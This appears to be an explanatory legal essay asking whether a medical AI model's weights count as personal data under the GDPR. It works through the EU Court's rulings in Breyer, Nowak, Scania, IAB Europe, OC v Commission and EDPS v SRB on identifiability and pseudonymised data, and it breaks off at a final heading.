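# Are the weights of a medical AI model personal data? What the EU Court's rulings in Breyer and EDPS v SRB settle and what they leave open

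## What is being asked, and what does EU law mean by personal data?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets the rules for handling personal data in the EU. Personal data means, roughly, information about a living person whom somebody could identify. A patient's hospital record is a clear example. Hospitals and companies also use such records to train AI models. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that determine what the model computes. Whether the weights are personal data is much less clear, because the file has no names or rows of patient data but may still carry traces of the people whose records were used in training.

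Suppose a hospital trains a model on 20,000 patient records and gives the weights to a company. A clinic uses the same model through a query service, sending questions and getting answers without receiving the weights. Later, someone posts the weights online for anyone to download.

The question is for whom, if anyone, the weights file is personal data. The numbers are the same whether the hospital, the company or a stranger holds them, but each holder knows and can do different things. The hospital still has the original records. The company has the file, plus whatever expertise and other data it can obtain. The clinic sees only the model's answers, though it may know some of the same patients. One can say almost nothing in advance about the people who download the posted file.

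### What is in a weights file

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, and the weights are those numbers. A toy version shows how training sets them. Suppose the hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay, using age alone:

predicted days = w × age + b

The weights are w and b. Training starts from arbitrary values, say w = 0.05 and b = 1, and then works through the records. For a patient aged 80 the model predicts 5 days, but this patient stayed 9. The training program now moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. In the standard method, gradient descent, the rule for w is:

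new w = old w − η × (predicted days − actual days) × age

Here η is a small step size that the developer chooses. With η at 0.00001, w rises from 0.05 to 0.0532. The next record changes w again, perhaps lowering it, and the program usually goes through all the records many times.

At the end the file holds two numbers. The 80-year-old's stay moved w by 0.0032, but nobody could work back from the final weights to that stay without already knowing almost everything about the other 19,999 patients. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, by Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE (2026), describes the weights of models this simple as aggregate statistics, much like an average. The comparison gets weaker as models grow, because large models have billions of weights and so have room to keep details of single records. The paper places trained models on a range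 from a summary of the records to a copy of them. Nobody can tell from file size alone where a particular medical model sits on that range.

Holding the weights also gives someone more control than querying the model. They can copy the file, run it as often as they like and inspect the numbers directly, and the hospital cannot take it back. The provider of a query service decides who may use it and what the model will answer, and can shut it down, although users keep the answers they have already received. In the example, the company holds the weights and the clinic only queries the model. The public posting gives everyone the same access as the company, but without whatever agreement the company had with the hospital.

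### Why the classification matters

Health data is among the most tightly regulated information in the EU. Article 9 of the GDPR makes it a special category, and anyone who processes it needs one of the exemptions in Article 9(2) as well as an ordinary legal basis. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. A weights file could therefore fall under some of the strictest rules in the regulation or under none of them, depending on how it is classified. Lundström and Slokenberga, legal scholars at Uppsala University, point out in *Evolution of Personal Data in the Court of Justice’s Case Law* that research on sensitive personal data requires ethical approval in Sweden, while research on a health dataset that is not personal does not. They add that the classification can decide whether an international study is feasible, because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside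 the EU. Data that falls outside the GDPR may still come under other legal or ethical requirements.

### The conditions in Article 4(1)

The definition of personal data in Article 4(1) of the GDPR covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The wording comes from a 1995 directive. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that the EU's governments want to keep the definition in a pending reform of the GDPR.

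"Any information" excludes very little. Lundström and Slokenberga observe that a devil's advocate could argue that even information about the weather meets the definition. "Natural person" means a human being as opposed to a company, and recital 27 excludes the dead. Some of the hospital's 20,000 patients will have died, and the GDPR does not protect their records, though national law may.

The other two parts of the definition cause most of the difficulty. The information must relate to a person, and that person must be identified or identifiable. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats these as separate tests in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the guidelines, data that fail either test are anonymous, and the results can differ from one holder to another. The EDPB adopted the guidelines in July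 2026 for public consultation, so they may change, and EDPB guidance does not bind the courts.

Information can meet the "relating to" condition by its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient by its content, because it describes the patient. The value of a house mainly describes the house, but it relates to the owner by its purpose when a tax office uses it to set the owner's bill. The EDPB's example of effect is a firm that collects the locations of its taxis to plan better routes. The same data shows when each driver takes a break, so the firm could treat drivers differently because of it. Less obviously, statistics about a group may relate to one member if some technique can extract that member's details from them. An argument that a model's weights relate to a person would have to start from this possibility.

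The identifiability condition concerns whether someone can pick the person out. The identifiers in Article 4(1) include names, identification numbers, location data and features of a person's physical, genetic or social identity. The EDPB takes identifying people to mean distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Its example is a street seen on a security camera, where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both. A viewer can single out that person without knowing their name. A hospital record with the name removed can also identify a patient if it combines a rare diagnosis with an age and a small town.

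In practice, data can meet one condition without the other. Researchers often want a dataset that describes real patients but does not let anyone find out who they are. Such data relates to people who are not identifiable. Nearly all the argument about ordinary patient records is about identifiability, because nobody doubts that a record is about its patient. With model weights, it is open to dispute both whether they relate to patients and whether those patients are identifiable.

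### "Means reasonably likely to be used"

The GDPR's articles don't specify how easy identification must be before a person counts as identifiable. The threshold is in recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and that courts use to interpret them. It requires considering all the means "reasonably likely to be used", whether "by the controller or by another person", to identify someone directly or indirectly. The controller is the party that decides why and how to process the data. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as the cost and time identification would take, given the technology available at the time and how it is developing.

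Drawing on the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, the EDPB explains that data can be anonymous even if the chance of identification is not zero, as long as it is insignificant in reality. The chance can be insignificant because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or is forbidden by law. The EDPB still reads "means" broadly. If a company lacks the skill to re-identify patients but could easily hire a firm that has it, the hired firm's technique counts among the company's own means. The EDPB also doesn't want holders to rely on a lack of motive, since motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident.

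The threshold also moves over time. As techniques improve and more outside information becomes available, data that was anonymous when a hospital released it can become personal, even if the data itself hasn't changed. This is a problem for a weights file on the public internet, because the hospital cannot recall the copies even if it reassesses its decision.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

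Suppose that, before training, the hospital replaces every patient's name with a code and locks the list of names and codes in a separate system. The records are now pseudonymised. Under Article 4(5), this means that nobody can attribute them to a particular patient without additional information, here the list, which the hospital must keep separately and protect. Pseudonymisation lowers the risk to patients, but the coded records remain personal data for the hospital because it can use the list to reverse the step at any time.

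Anonymous data is data from which no one can be identified by the means recital 26 covers. It may never have concerned an identifiable person, or it may be personal data that was altered enough to prevent identification. The hospital's average length of stay across all 20,000 patients would normally qualify. Deleting the names would often not be enough, for the reason given in the street camera example.

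Recital 26 bears on whether the coded records are personal data for someone who has no access to the list. It provides that pseudonymised data "which could be attributed to a natural person by the use of additional information" counts as information on an identifiable person. Many lawyers and researchers took this to mean that pseudonymised data is always personal data, whoever has it. That sentence does not specify, however, who must be able to attribute the data to a person, which is the central question in the older dispute about identifiability.

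### The absolute and the relative approach

A woman opens a library book about living with epilepsy and finds a slip marked "Borrower 4417, due 3 March". The librarian can look up the borrower's name from that number, but the woman can't.

On the absolute approach, the slip is personal data for both of them, because someone can identify the borrower. On the relative approach, it is personal data for the librarian but anonymous for the woman, unless she has a realistic way of getting the name, such as a friend at the library desk. The absolute approach keeps the borrower protected when the slip changes hands, but it places legal duties on people who have no idea whom they owe them to. The relative approach spares those people, but nobody can then tell whether the slip is personal data just by reading it.

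Both sides can cite recital 26. The words "or by another person" support looking beyond the holder, while "reasonably likely" supports considering what would realistically happen in a given holder's hands. Regulators are also split. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, described anonymisation as irreversible de-identification. Lundström and Slokenberga found that the French data protection authority's guidance in February 2026 still required that identifying anyone be impossible in practice, by any means whatsoever. They place the Irish authority on the relative side.

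The demand for zero risk is better kept separate from the absolute approach, though Lundström and Slokenberga treat them as more or less one position. The demand for zero risk concerns how small the chance of identification must be, while the absolute approach concerns whose ability to identify someone counts. A regulator could accept a small residual risk and still insist on counting everyone's means of identification. The two questions can easily have different answers for a model that leaks a little information to a skilled attacker and nothing to anyone else.

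Even on the relative approach, whether data are personal for a holder can depend on another party's position. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends an independent research institute excerpts of patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. The institute decides for itself what to do with the excerpts, so its own means of identifying the patients count. If it worked only on the hospital's behalf, it would be a processor, the GDPR's term for a party that handles personal data for a controller. The excerpts would then be personal data for the institute because they are personal data for the hospital. The company in the running example could be in either position, depending on whether it uses the weights for its own ends or runs the model for the hospital.

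The CJEU has leaned towards the relative approach twice. In *Breyer* (2016), it tied the status of IP addresses to the means available to the website operator that stored them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that pseudonymised comments are not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. Neither dispute involved an AI model.

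## How did Breyer tie identifiability to the means of the holder?

Patrick Breyer, a German activist and politician, visited several public websites of German federal institutions, most of which logged every visit. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the logs recorded the page or file requested, any search terms, the time, the amount of data transferred, whether the request succeeded, and the visitor's IP address. The institutions kept the logs to fend off cyberattacks and help prosecute the attackers. Breyer asked the German courts to stop the state from storing his IP address after each visit, except where it needed the address to restore service after a fault.

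An IP address is a series of digits that lets data reach the right computer on a network. The addresses in this case were dynamic: the internet provider assigned a new one each time the customer connected. The provider kept a record of which device had which address at what time, and no public file contained that information. The websites therefore had an address and a time but no name. Breyer's internet provider was like the librarian in the earlier example, who can look up the borrower's number.

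Breyer lost at first instance and won in part on appeal. The appeal court held that his IP address was personal data in the state's hands only for visits in which he had revealed who he was, for instance by typing in an email address that included his name, because the state could then connect his name to the IP address. For other visits, only the internet provider could make that connection. Both sides appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the definition of personal data. In such a reference, the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court then decides the dispute.

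The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that the logs contained information about Breyer, since they showed that he had used certain websites on certain dates. The remaining question was whether he was identifiable. German academics disagreed about this, and the Bundesgerichtshof set out their two positions. Under the "objective" criterion, which is the same as the absolute approach, the IP address could be personal data for the website operator because the internet provider knew whose it was. Under the "relative" criterion, the address was personal data only for the internet provider, because the website operator could not identify Breyer without disproportionate effort.

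### The reasoning, step by step

The CJEU had held in 2011, in *Scarlet Extended*, that IP addresses were personal data. But in that case internet providers were collecting the addresses, and they knew their customers. The judges in *Breyer* treated whether the addresses were also personal data for a website as a new question, and they decided it under the 1995 directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

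The Court first found that Breyer was not an "identified" person, because a dynamic IP address does not by itself reveal who owns the computer or who was using it. To decide whether he was "identifiable", the Court looked at the definition of personal data, which covers people who can be identified "directly or indirectly". It inferred from "indirectly" that information can be personal data even if it is not enough on its own to identify anyone. Recital 26 of the directive also counted the means of "any other person" besides the controller. The Court concluded in paragraph 43 that one person need not hold all the information needed to identify someone, so the state could not win simply because somebody else held the names.

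It was not enough for Breyer that the internet provider held the records needed to identify him. The Court also asked whether combining the IP address with those records was a means "likely reasonably to be used". Under paragraph 46, which sets a limit that later rulings have repeated, a means does not count if the law prohibits the identification, or if identification is practically impossible because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, so that the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant".

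The Court took this limit from its Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule. As quoted in Stalla-Bourdillon's *Case Law, CJEU* (2016), he argued that one can always imagine a third party, however inaccessible, who has the missing information or might have it one day. The words "likely reasonably" would therefore exclude almost nothing unless the law counted only third parties whom the holder could reasonably approach. He added that an internet provider was not an imaginary third party, because everyone knows that it has the customer's details. The judges did not cite that passage. Stalla-Bourdillon thought the omission made the judgment slightly better, because on one reading of the passage IP addresses would always be personal data as long as internet providers exist.

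In paragraphs 47 to 49 the Court applied the limit to the German websites. German law barred internet providers from giving a customer's details directly to a website operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could contact the competent authority, which could get the details from the provider and bring criminal proceedings. If the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed this account of German law, the operator had a means of identifying visitors with the help of the authority and the provider. The Court therefore ruled that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has "the legal means" to identify the visitor using the provider's additional data.

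The Court took a broad view of what counts as a means. The route through the authorities was indirect and, as the Court described it, existed in particular for cyberattacks. Yet its existence was enough to make the stored addresses personal data. The Court did not require the operator to have used it, or to have any reason to suspect Breyer of an attack. The ruling also limits how far a holder can rely on the words "prohibited by law". The direct route to Breyer's name was prohibited, but the addresses were still personal data because a lawful indirect route existed.

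Breyer's success on the definition did not make the logs illegal, because a holder of personal data may still have a lawful ground for keeping it. The Bundesgerichtshof had also asked about a German statute that, on the usual reading, barred websites from storing such data after a visit merely to keep their services running. The CJEU held that the statute was too strict because it left no room to weigh the operator's legitimate interests against the visitor's rights.

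### Why lawyers read the ruling both ways

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from these paragraphs. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2017) concluded in *Breyer case of the Court of Justice of the European Union* that the Court favours an objective approach, which he thought followed directly from the words "any other person". Stalla-Bourdillon wrote that the Court "certainly rejects the relative approach", although she also saw signs of a test based on the risk of identification. Lodie (2024) traces the relative approach to *Breyer* in a European Law Blog post on "the limitation of the relative approach". Lundström and Slokenberga think that the Court appears to have taken a relative approach but did not rule out the objective one. The website operator's means may simply have been the most relevant to examine on those facts.

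Some of this disagreement is about what "relative" means. The German appeal court had used a narrow relative test, considering only what the website could work out from its own information. The CJEU clearly rejected that test, but it still considered the website's position when it considered what the website could obtain from other people. Readers who take "relative" to mean "using only the holder's own information" will therefore think the CJEU rejected the relative approach, while those who take it to mean "depending on who the holder is" will think the court accepted it.

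The structure of the Court's reasoning favours the relative reading. On the absolute approach, the Court could have stopped once it was clear that the internet provider knew Breyer's name. It would have had no reason to consider, in paragraphs 45 to 48, whether German law gave the website operator a way to obtain that name. In its answer to the Bundesgerichtshof, the Court also classified the address only "in relation to" the website operator. The main counterargument is that the Bundesgerichtshof had asked only about that operator, so the answer doesn't show what the Court would have said about anyone else.

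Zuiderveen Borgesius considers a visitor whose foreign internet provider refuses to cooperate with the website and ignores court orders. He accepts that the visitor's IP address might then not be personal data for the website, even though the provider knows exactly who the visitor is. This is hard to reconcile with an absolute approach, and it puts his "objective" approach closer to the relative one than its name suggests.

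He also lists what the Court did not decide. It did not say whether static IP addresses, which stay the same and make returning visitors easier to recognise, are personal data for websites, or whether dynamic addresses always are. If every computer in an office shares one address, for example, the address may not be enough to identify a visitor unless the employer can and will say who was using the website. The Court also left open whether it is enough that some third party, no matter who, can identify the person. It did not discuss singling out someone without knowing their name, as a company can do with a tracking cookie. The Article 29 Working Party regarded this as identification. Recital 26 of the GDPR mentions singling out as an example of a means of identification, while recital 26 of the directive did not.

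### What four later rulings added

The CJEU returned to the definition of personal data several times before it decided *EDPS v SRB*. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the main issue was the "relating to" condition. Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam and asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner took its side. The CJEU held that Nowak's answers related to him in all three ways, by content, purpose and effect. They showed what he knew and how he thought, the institute had collected them to assess him, and the result could affect his chances of entering the profession. The examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner, because the same information can relate to several people. The exam questions were not Nowak's personal data.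 The Court contrasted an exam with a representative survey, which aims at information that is independent of the individual. It also considered it irrelevant whether the examiner knew whose script he was marking, because the institute could match the candidate number to a name "easily and infallibly". The relative approach would give the same result, because the institute itself held the script and refused to hand it over, although the Court's reasoning sounds like the absolute approach.

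*Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023) concerned data that passes from one holder to another. A German association of vehicle parts wholesalers wanted better access to Scania's repair information, including the identification numbers of its trucks. Scania may not know who drives a given truck, but the truck's registration certificate shows the number next to the name and address of the certificate's holder. The CJEU held that the number becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to associate it with a specific person. It then went further than in *Breyer*, holding that if the businesses that receive the numbers have such means, the numbers are personal data for them and also, "indirectly", for the manufacturer that supplies them, even if they are not in themselves personal data for the manufacturer. A holder must therefore consider what its recipients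 could find out as well as what it could find out itself. The Court did not explain what "indirectly" involves, but it treated making the numbers available as processing by the manufacturer. This suggests that the manufacturer's duties concern the handover more than the numbers in its own files. The law firm Matheson notes in *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"* that the Court again avoided a clear choice between the relative and objective approaches.

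The next dispute involved IAB Europe, an online advertising industry body based in Belgium. It designed a framework for recording whether internet users consent to the use of their data. The framework stores each user's choices as a string of letters and characters, which can be linked to the user's IP address using a cookie. The Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000. As Orrick's *CJEU Issues Landmark Adtech Decision on Personal Data and Joint Control* (2024) reports, IAB Europe replied that it did not combine the strings with IP addresses and had no access to the data its members processed. In *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024), the CJEU held that the strings were still personal data. Lodie observes that part of the reasoning looks absolute, because the Court said that IAB Europe's own inability to combine the data could not change the result. But he thinks the decisive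 fact was that IAB Europe's members had to give it, on request, all the information it needed to identify the users. From this the Court concluded, subject to checks by the Belgian court, that IAB Europe had reasonable means of identifying them. The members' duty to supply information had the same function as the legal channels in *Breyer*. The ruling suggests that a holder can't make data anonymous for itself just by leaving the identifying information with partners who must provide it when asked.

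On the same day, 7 March 2024, the Court ruled on a press release from the European Anti-Fraud Office that accused a Greek scientist of fraud. The release did not name her, but it mentioned that she was young, that her father worked at the same Greek university, and that she had led a project with a grant of about €1.1 million from the European Research Council's executive agency. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. The General Court, which heard her claim for damages first, discounted this because the journalist was a specialist who already knew about her and not an "average reader". The *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), usually called *OC v Commission*, overturned that decision. Press releases are meant for journalists in particular, so the General Court should not have treated them differently from ordinary readers. Scientists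 in the same field could recognise her without disproportionate effort. Strangers could search the agency's website, where descriptions of some 70 Greek projects gave details such as the project manager's name, the host institution or the amount of funding. She did not have to prove that any of these people had identified her. The case went back to the General Court, which ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000 in *OC v European Commission* (2025).

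OLAF knew who the scientist was, since it had investigated her and recommended criminal proceedings, but the Court examined what readers of the press release could find out. When someone publishes information, the relevant means include those of the people likely to read it, some of whom will know a great deal. Lundström and Slokenberga suggest that the Court had an average recipient in mind, but that is hard to reconcile with its reliance on scientists who knew the researcher's professional background. The Court also said expressly that the journalist's success in identifying her was not enough by itself to make the press release personal data. This does not fit the opposite reading, that information is personal data as soon as anyone identifies the person.

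*OC v Commission* also shows that identifiability can depend on the size of the search required. Browsing 70 project descriptions was not disproportionate, but Lodie asks whether the answer would have been the same with several thousand. The Court gave no figure for where reasonable effort ends, but it made clear that readers' motives matter, because an accusation of fraud is likely to make people curious enough to look.

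### The test before SRB

The CJEU decided *Breyer* and *OC v Commission* under legislation other than the GDPR, but this matters little. *Breyer* applied the earlier directive, and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the Court to reach almost the same result under the GDPR. *OC v Commission* applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, and the Court held that the definition of personal data in that regulation must have the same meaning as in the GDPR. Before *EDPS v SRB*, one could therefore determine whether information was personal data as follows.

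1. Check whether the content, purpose or effect of the information links it to a particular person. If none of them does, the information is not personal data.
2. Check whether the information identifies that person by itself. If it does, it is personal data.
3. If it does not, work out what additional information would identify the person and who has it. It does not matter that the holder lacks it.
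4. Look for a realistic way for the holder to make the connection, including with help from authorities, business partners or public sources. Leave out any route that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate time, money and labour. If a route remains, the information is personal data for the holder, even if the holder has never used it.
5. If the holder passes the information on or publishes it, repeat step 4 for the people who will receive it. If they can identify the person, the information is personal data for them and, under *Scania*, indirectly for the party that supplied it.
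6. If neither the holder nor any recipient has such a route, but someone else could still identify the person, the case law gave no firm answer. On the relative reading of *Breyer* the information was not personal data for that holder, while on the absolute reading it was. Coded data whose key stays with the sender raises exactly this problem, and it came before the Court in *EDPS v SRB*.

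## What did EDPS v SRB decide, and what did it leave undecided?

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it wrote down or converted investments in the Spanish bank Banco Popular and transferred the bank to Banco Santander. It then had to decide whether to compensate the shareholders and creditors, which depended on whether they would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. The SRB asked the auditing firm Deloitte to assess this, published a version of the result, and invited the investors to comment.

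According to the CJEU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), investors first had to register with proof of their identity and of what they had owned. The SRB then emailed each of them a personal link to an online form with seven questions. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants, and each comment got a random 33-digit code. The SRB staff who sorted the comments could not see the registration data or the key that connected codes to names. Two algorithms flagged 20,101 comments as identical, and the SRB assessed only the first copy of each.

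In June 2019 the SRB sent Deloitte the 1,104 comments that concerned its valuation, grouped by theme, through a secure server. Deloitte also received the codes, which were meant to let the SRB prove later that it had considered every comment. Deloitte never had access to the registration data, so only the SRB could link a code to a name. A hospital does much the same when it sends coded patient records to an outside laboratory and keeps the list of names.

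### The complaints and the first ruling

In late 2019 investors sent five complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned that Deloitte would receive their comments. Regulation 2018/1725, the EU institutions' counterpart to the GDPR, requires a controller to tell people who will receive their personal data, and Article 13 of the GDPR contains the same duty. The SRB replied that Deloitte had not received personal data.

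The EDPS reprimanded the SRB in June 2020. After a review, it dropped the reprimand in November because of the safeguards the SRB had used, but it still found that the SRB had broken the rule. In its view, data are anonymous only if no additional information exists that could link them to a person. The SRB still had such information, so the EDPS considered the comments pseudonymised and therefore personal data, even though one organisation had the comments and another had the names.

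The SRB challenged this decision before the General Court, which hears such cases at first instance. The General Court annulled the decision in *SRB v EDPS* (2023) for two reasons. The first concerned the "relating to" condition. The EDPS had assumed that any personal opinion is personal data, and it admitted at the hearing that it had not examined what the complainants wrote. The General Court held that the EDPS should have checked whether the content, purpose or effect of the comments linked them to a particular person.

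The other reason concerned identifiability. The General Court compared Deloitte to the website operator in *Breyer* and the SRB to the internet provider that knew the customer's name. The EDPS therefore had to put itself "in Deloitte's position" and find out whether Deloitte had a legal and practical way of getting the names, but it had only considered what the SRB could do. The General Court found only that the EDPS had not done the work needed to show that the comments were personal data. It did not find that they were anonymous for Deloitte.

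### What each side wanted from the appeal

The EDPS appealed with the support of the EDPB, while the European Commission backed the SRB. In its published speech at the hearing, the EDPS (2025) denied that it was defending the absolute approach. It argued that data protection law would become "borderless and unenforceable" if every conceivable way of identifying someone counted. It wanted a test based on the actual circumstances, including who is working with whom. The SRB and Deloitte were handling the comments for a common purpose under a contract, unlike the unconnected parties in *Breyer* and *Scania*, so the EDPS considered it artificial to judge Deloitte's position separately.

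It objected mainly that what it called the "strict relative" approach would make anonymisation too easy. A controller could have different parties hold the data and the key, then declare the data anonymous. Whether the data were personal would also depend on countless potential recipients whose means of identifying people nobody could foresee. The SRB and the Commission replied that people have no interest in hearing about a recipient who cannot identify them.

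Advocate General Dean Spielmann gave his opinion in February 2025 (CJEU, 2025). He agreed with the EDPS about opinions and the duty to inform, but with the SRB about pseudonymised data. The judges reached the same result on all three points in September. As in *OC v Commission*, they read the definition of personal data in Regulation 2018/1725 the same way as the GDPR's, so their interpretation also applies to hospitals and companies.

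### Opinions relate to their authors

The CJEU first held, in paragraphs 55 to 60, that personal opinions, as an expression of someone's thinking, are "necessarily closely linked" to that person. Since nobody disputed that the comments expressed the commenters' own views, the EDPS did not have to analyse them further. The Court added that content, purpose and effect are alternative tests, so information that relates to someone by its content does not need to pass the other two. It relied on *Nowak*, where it had accepted that an examiner's comments related to the examiner simply because they expressed the examiner's assessment.

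Spielmann was a little more cautious. He proposed only a presumption that an opinion relates to its author, which a controller could rebut. To decide whether an opinion also relates to the person it describes, he would still examine its content, purpose and effect. A doctor's note that a patient is probably depressed would therefore be presumed to relate to the doctor, and would relate to the patient because of its content.

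He also argued that a collection of opinions still relates to the people who expressed them, which mattered because the SRB had filtered and grouped the comments before sending them. Otherwise, a controller could escape the "relating to" condition just by pooling several people's views. The identifiability condition covers whether anyone can pick out an individual from the pool. The judges did not comment on this argument. It may not extend to a trained model, which also draws on many people's records, because a weights file contains only numbers, whereas Deloitte received readable comments.

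### Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone

In its second holding, in paragraphs 68 to 90, the Court ruled against the EDPS. It held that one must examine in each case whether the person is identifiable, because the existence of a key somewhere does not always make pseudonymised data personal data.

The Court started from the definitions. The definition of personal data does not mention pseudonymisation. Pseudonymisation presupposes that identifying information exists, so the Court reasoned that pseudonymised data is not always anonymous. But if the protective measures prevent someone who has the data from identifying the person, they can affect whether the data is personal for that holder.

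Applying this, the Court held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB because it had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the protective measures while it had control of the comments. The measures also had to actually prevent Deloitte from working out who wrote the comments in some other way, such as by cross-checking them with other information. Removing names and withholding the key from Deloitte would not be enough if, for instance, an investor had described a dispute with the bank that a newspaper had also covered.

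The EDPS relied on the sentence about pseudonymised data in recital 16 of the regulation, which matches recital 26 of the GDPR. The Court read that sentence together with the ones after it, which concern the means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person. If pseudonymised data were always personal data for everyone, those later sentences would have no practical effect on such data.

The EDPS also relied on the recital's reference to identification by "another person". The Court answered in paragraph 87 that this covers only people who have, or may have, access to the means of identification. It explained its earlier rulings in the same way. The controllers in *Breyer* and *IAB Europe* had a legal means of obtaining the identifying information, and the ruling in *OC v Commission* depended on what readers could find out.

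There was also a practical argument, because some data protection duties, such as telling people what happens to their data, require the holder to know who those people are. The Court held in paragraph 89 that such duties cannot fall on a body that is "in no way in a position" to identify them. Spielmann had argued that the holder might otherwise have to try to identify people just to comply. He thought people would still have some protection, because a holder that causes harm by disclosing data could be liable under other laws.

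The ruling therefore fills the gap left by the earlier cases. Pseudonymised data can be personal for a party that can identify the person, but not for one that has no realistic way of doing so. The threshold for falling outside the definition is still demanding. *CJEU Advocate General Supports Pragmatic Definition of Personal Data* (Cooper, 2025) highlights Spielmann's statement that data escapes the definition only if the risk of identification is "non-existent or insignificant". The Court also cited its earlier case law on insignificant risk.

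### Passing the data on

The EDPB had warned that if pseudonymised data stopped being personal once it left the controller, recipients could share it, publish it or send it abroad without restriction. The Court responded in paragraphs 84 and 85, probably the most difficult part of the judgment.

The CJEU began with *Scania*, under which data that a holder supplies to someone able to identify people is personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the supplier. It applied the same idea to later transfers of pseudonymised data. If "it cannot be ruled out" that a third party has reasonable means of identifying people, those people are identifiable for the purposes of both the transfer and the third party's later use of the data.

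Suppose a hospital sends coded records to a laboratory that cannot identify the patients. The laboratory later passes the records to an insurer, which can identify the patients by matching dates and treatments with its own claims. The records are personal data for the insurer, and the transfer to the insurer also falls under data protection law, even though the laboratory could not identify the patients itself.

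Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls part of this paradoxical, because a recipient may have to take precautions against identification by others, and be able to prove that it did, even though the data is not personal for it. The recipient may not even know that the next recipient can identify anyone. Chiara still cites this duty to argue against the idea that anyone can freely exploit data that falls outside the definition of personal data.

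The judgment does not make clear how the law applies before the transfer. Paragraph 85 covers the transfer and the third party's later processing, which suggests that the laboratory's own storage and analysis of the records stay outside the law until it decides to share them. The words "cannot be ruled out" are also hard to reconcile with the usual test, under which a small enough risk of identification normally does not count, because one can rarely rule out that some recipient has useful information. The Court probably didn't mean to introduce a stricter test for transfers, since it still referred to means "reasonably" allowing identification, but a cautious lawyer could not ignore the phrase. The phrase matters most for anyone who wants to publish data, because they cannot check what every future recipient knows.

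### Whose position counts

The SRB lost because of the third holding, in paragraphs 99 to 115, even though the comments may not have been personal data for Deloitte. The CJEU held that the perspective from which to judge whether someone is identifiable depends on the circumstances of the processing. For the duty to tell people about recipients of their data, that perspective is the controller's at the time it collects the data.

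This follows from the purpose of the duty, which is to tell people who may receive their data so that they can decide whether to provide it and can later defend their rights against the recipients. The SRB owes the duty to the investors, and the duty arises before Deloitte has received anything. If it depended on Deloitte's ability to identify people, nobody could check whether the SRB had complied until after it had sent the comments, when it would be too late for an investor to refuse to provide them.

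Spielmann used this to explain why the General Court's comparison with *Breyer* had failed. Breyer's dispute was with the website operator, so the relevant means of identification were the operator's. The investors' complaint was against the SRB. In both cases, the relevant perspective was that of the party whose duty was in dispute, although the judges did not state this as a general rule.

A hospital must therefore tell patients that an outside laboratory will receive their coded records, even if the laboratory cannot identify anyone. It is less clear what the hospital must do if it chooses the laboratory years after collecting the records. Spielmann thought the duty arises, at the latest, once the controller knows who the recipient is, but the judges referred only to the time of collection. They did not need to decide whose perspective applies to other duties, such as keeping data secure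 or answering a patient's request for access.

### Who won?

In EDPS v SRB, the CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment in the SRB's favour, although people often say that the SRB won. The SRB did win the argument about pseudonymised data, which is the holding many people remember. The Court's press office stated in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) that the General Court had been correct on that point. But the CJEU rejected the SRB's claim that the information was not personal data, without sending that part of the case back. It held in paragraph 120 that the comments were personal data for the purposes of the duty to inform, because the SRB had everything it needed to identify the people who wrote them.

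Only the SRB's complaint about the EDPS's procedure went back to the General Court. The SRB argued that the EDPS had denied it access to the file and a proper hearing. The General Court never ruled on this complaint. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the court accepted the withdrawal of the case on 19 December 2025, after the SRB and the EDPS agreed to pay their own costs. The EDPS's finding against the SRB stands because no judgment annulling it remains.

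Lawyers still describe the result differently. Of those LaCasse consulted, Sebastian Kraska said that the SRB "ultimately lost the case", while Ulrich Baumgartner thought that the CJEU had essentially confirmed the General Court's view of pseudonymised data. Thomas Zerdick, the EDPS's head of supervision and enforcement, said that the withdrawal does not affect the CJEU's judgment, which remains binding. These statements are compatible. The EDPS won the dispute over the privacy statement but failed to establish the rule on pseudonymised data that it had relied on, an outcome Chiara calls a Pyrrhic victory.

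### Does the ruling confirm the relative approach?

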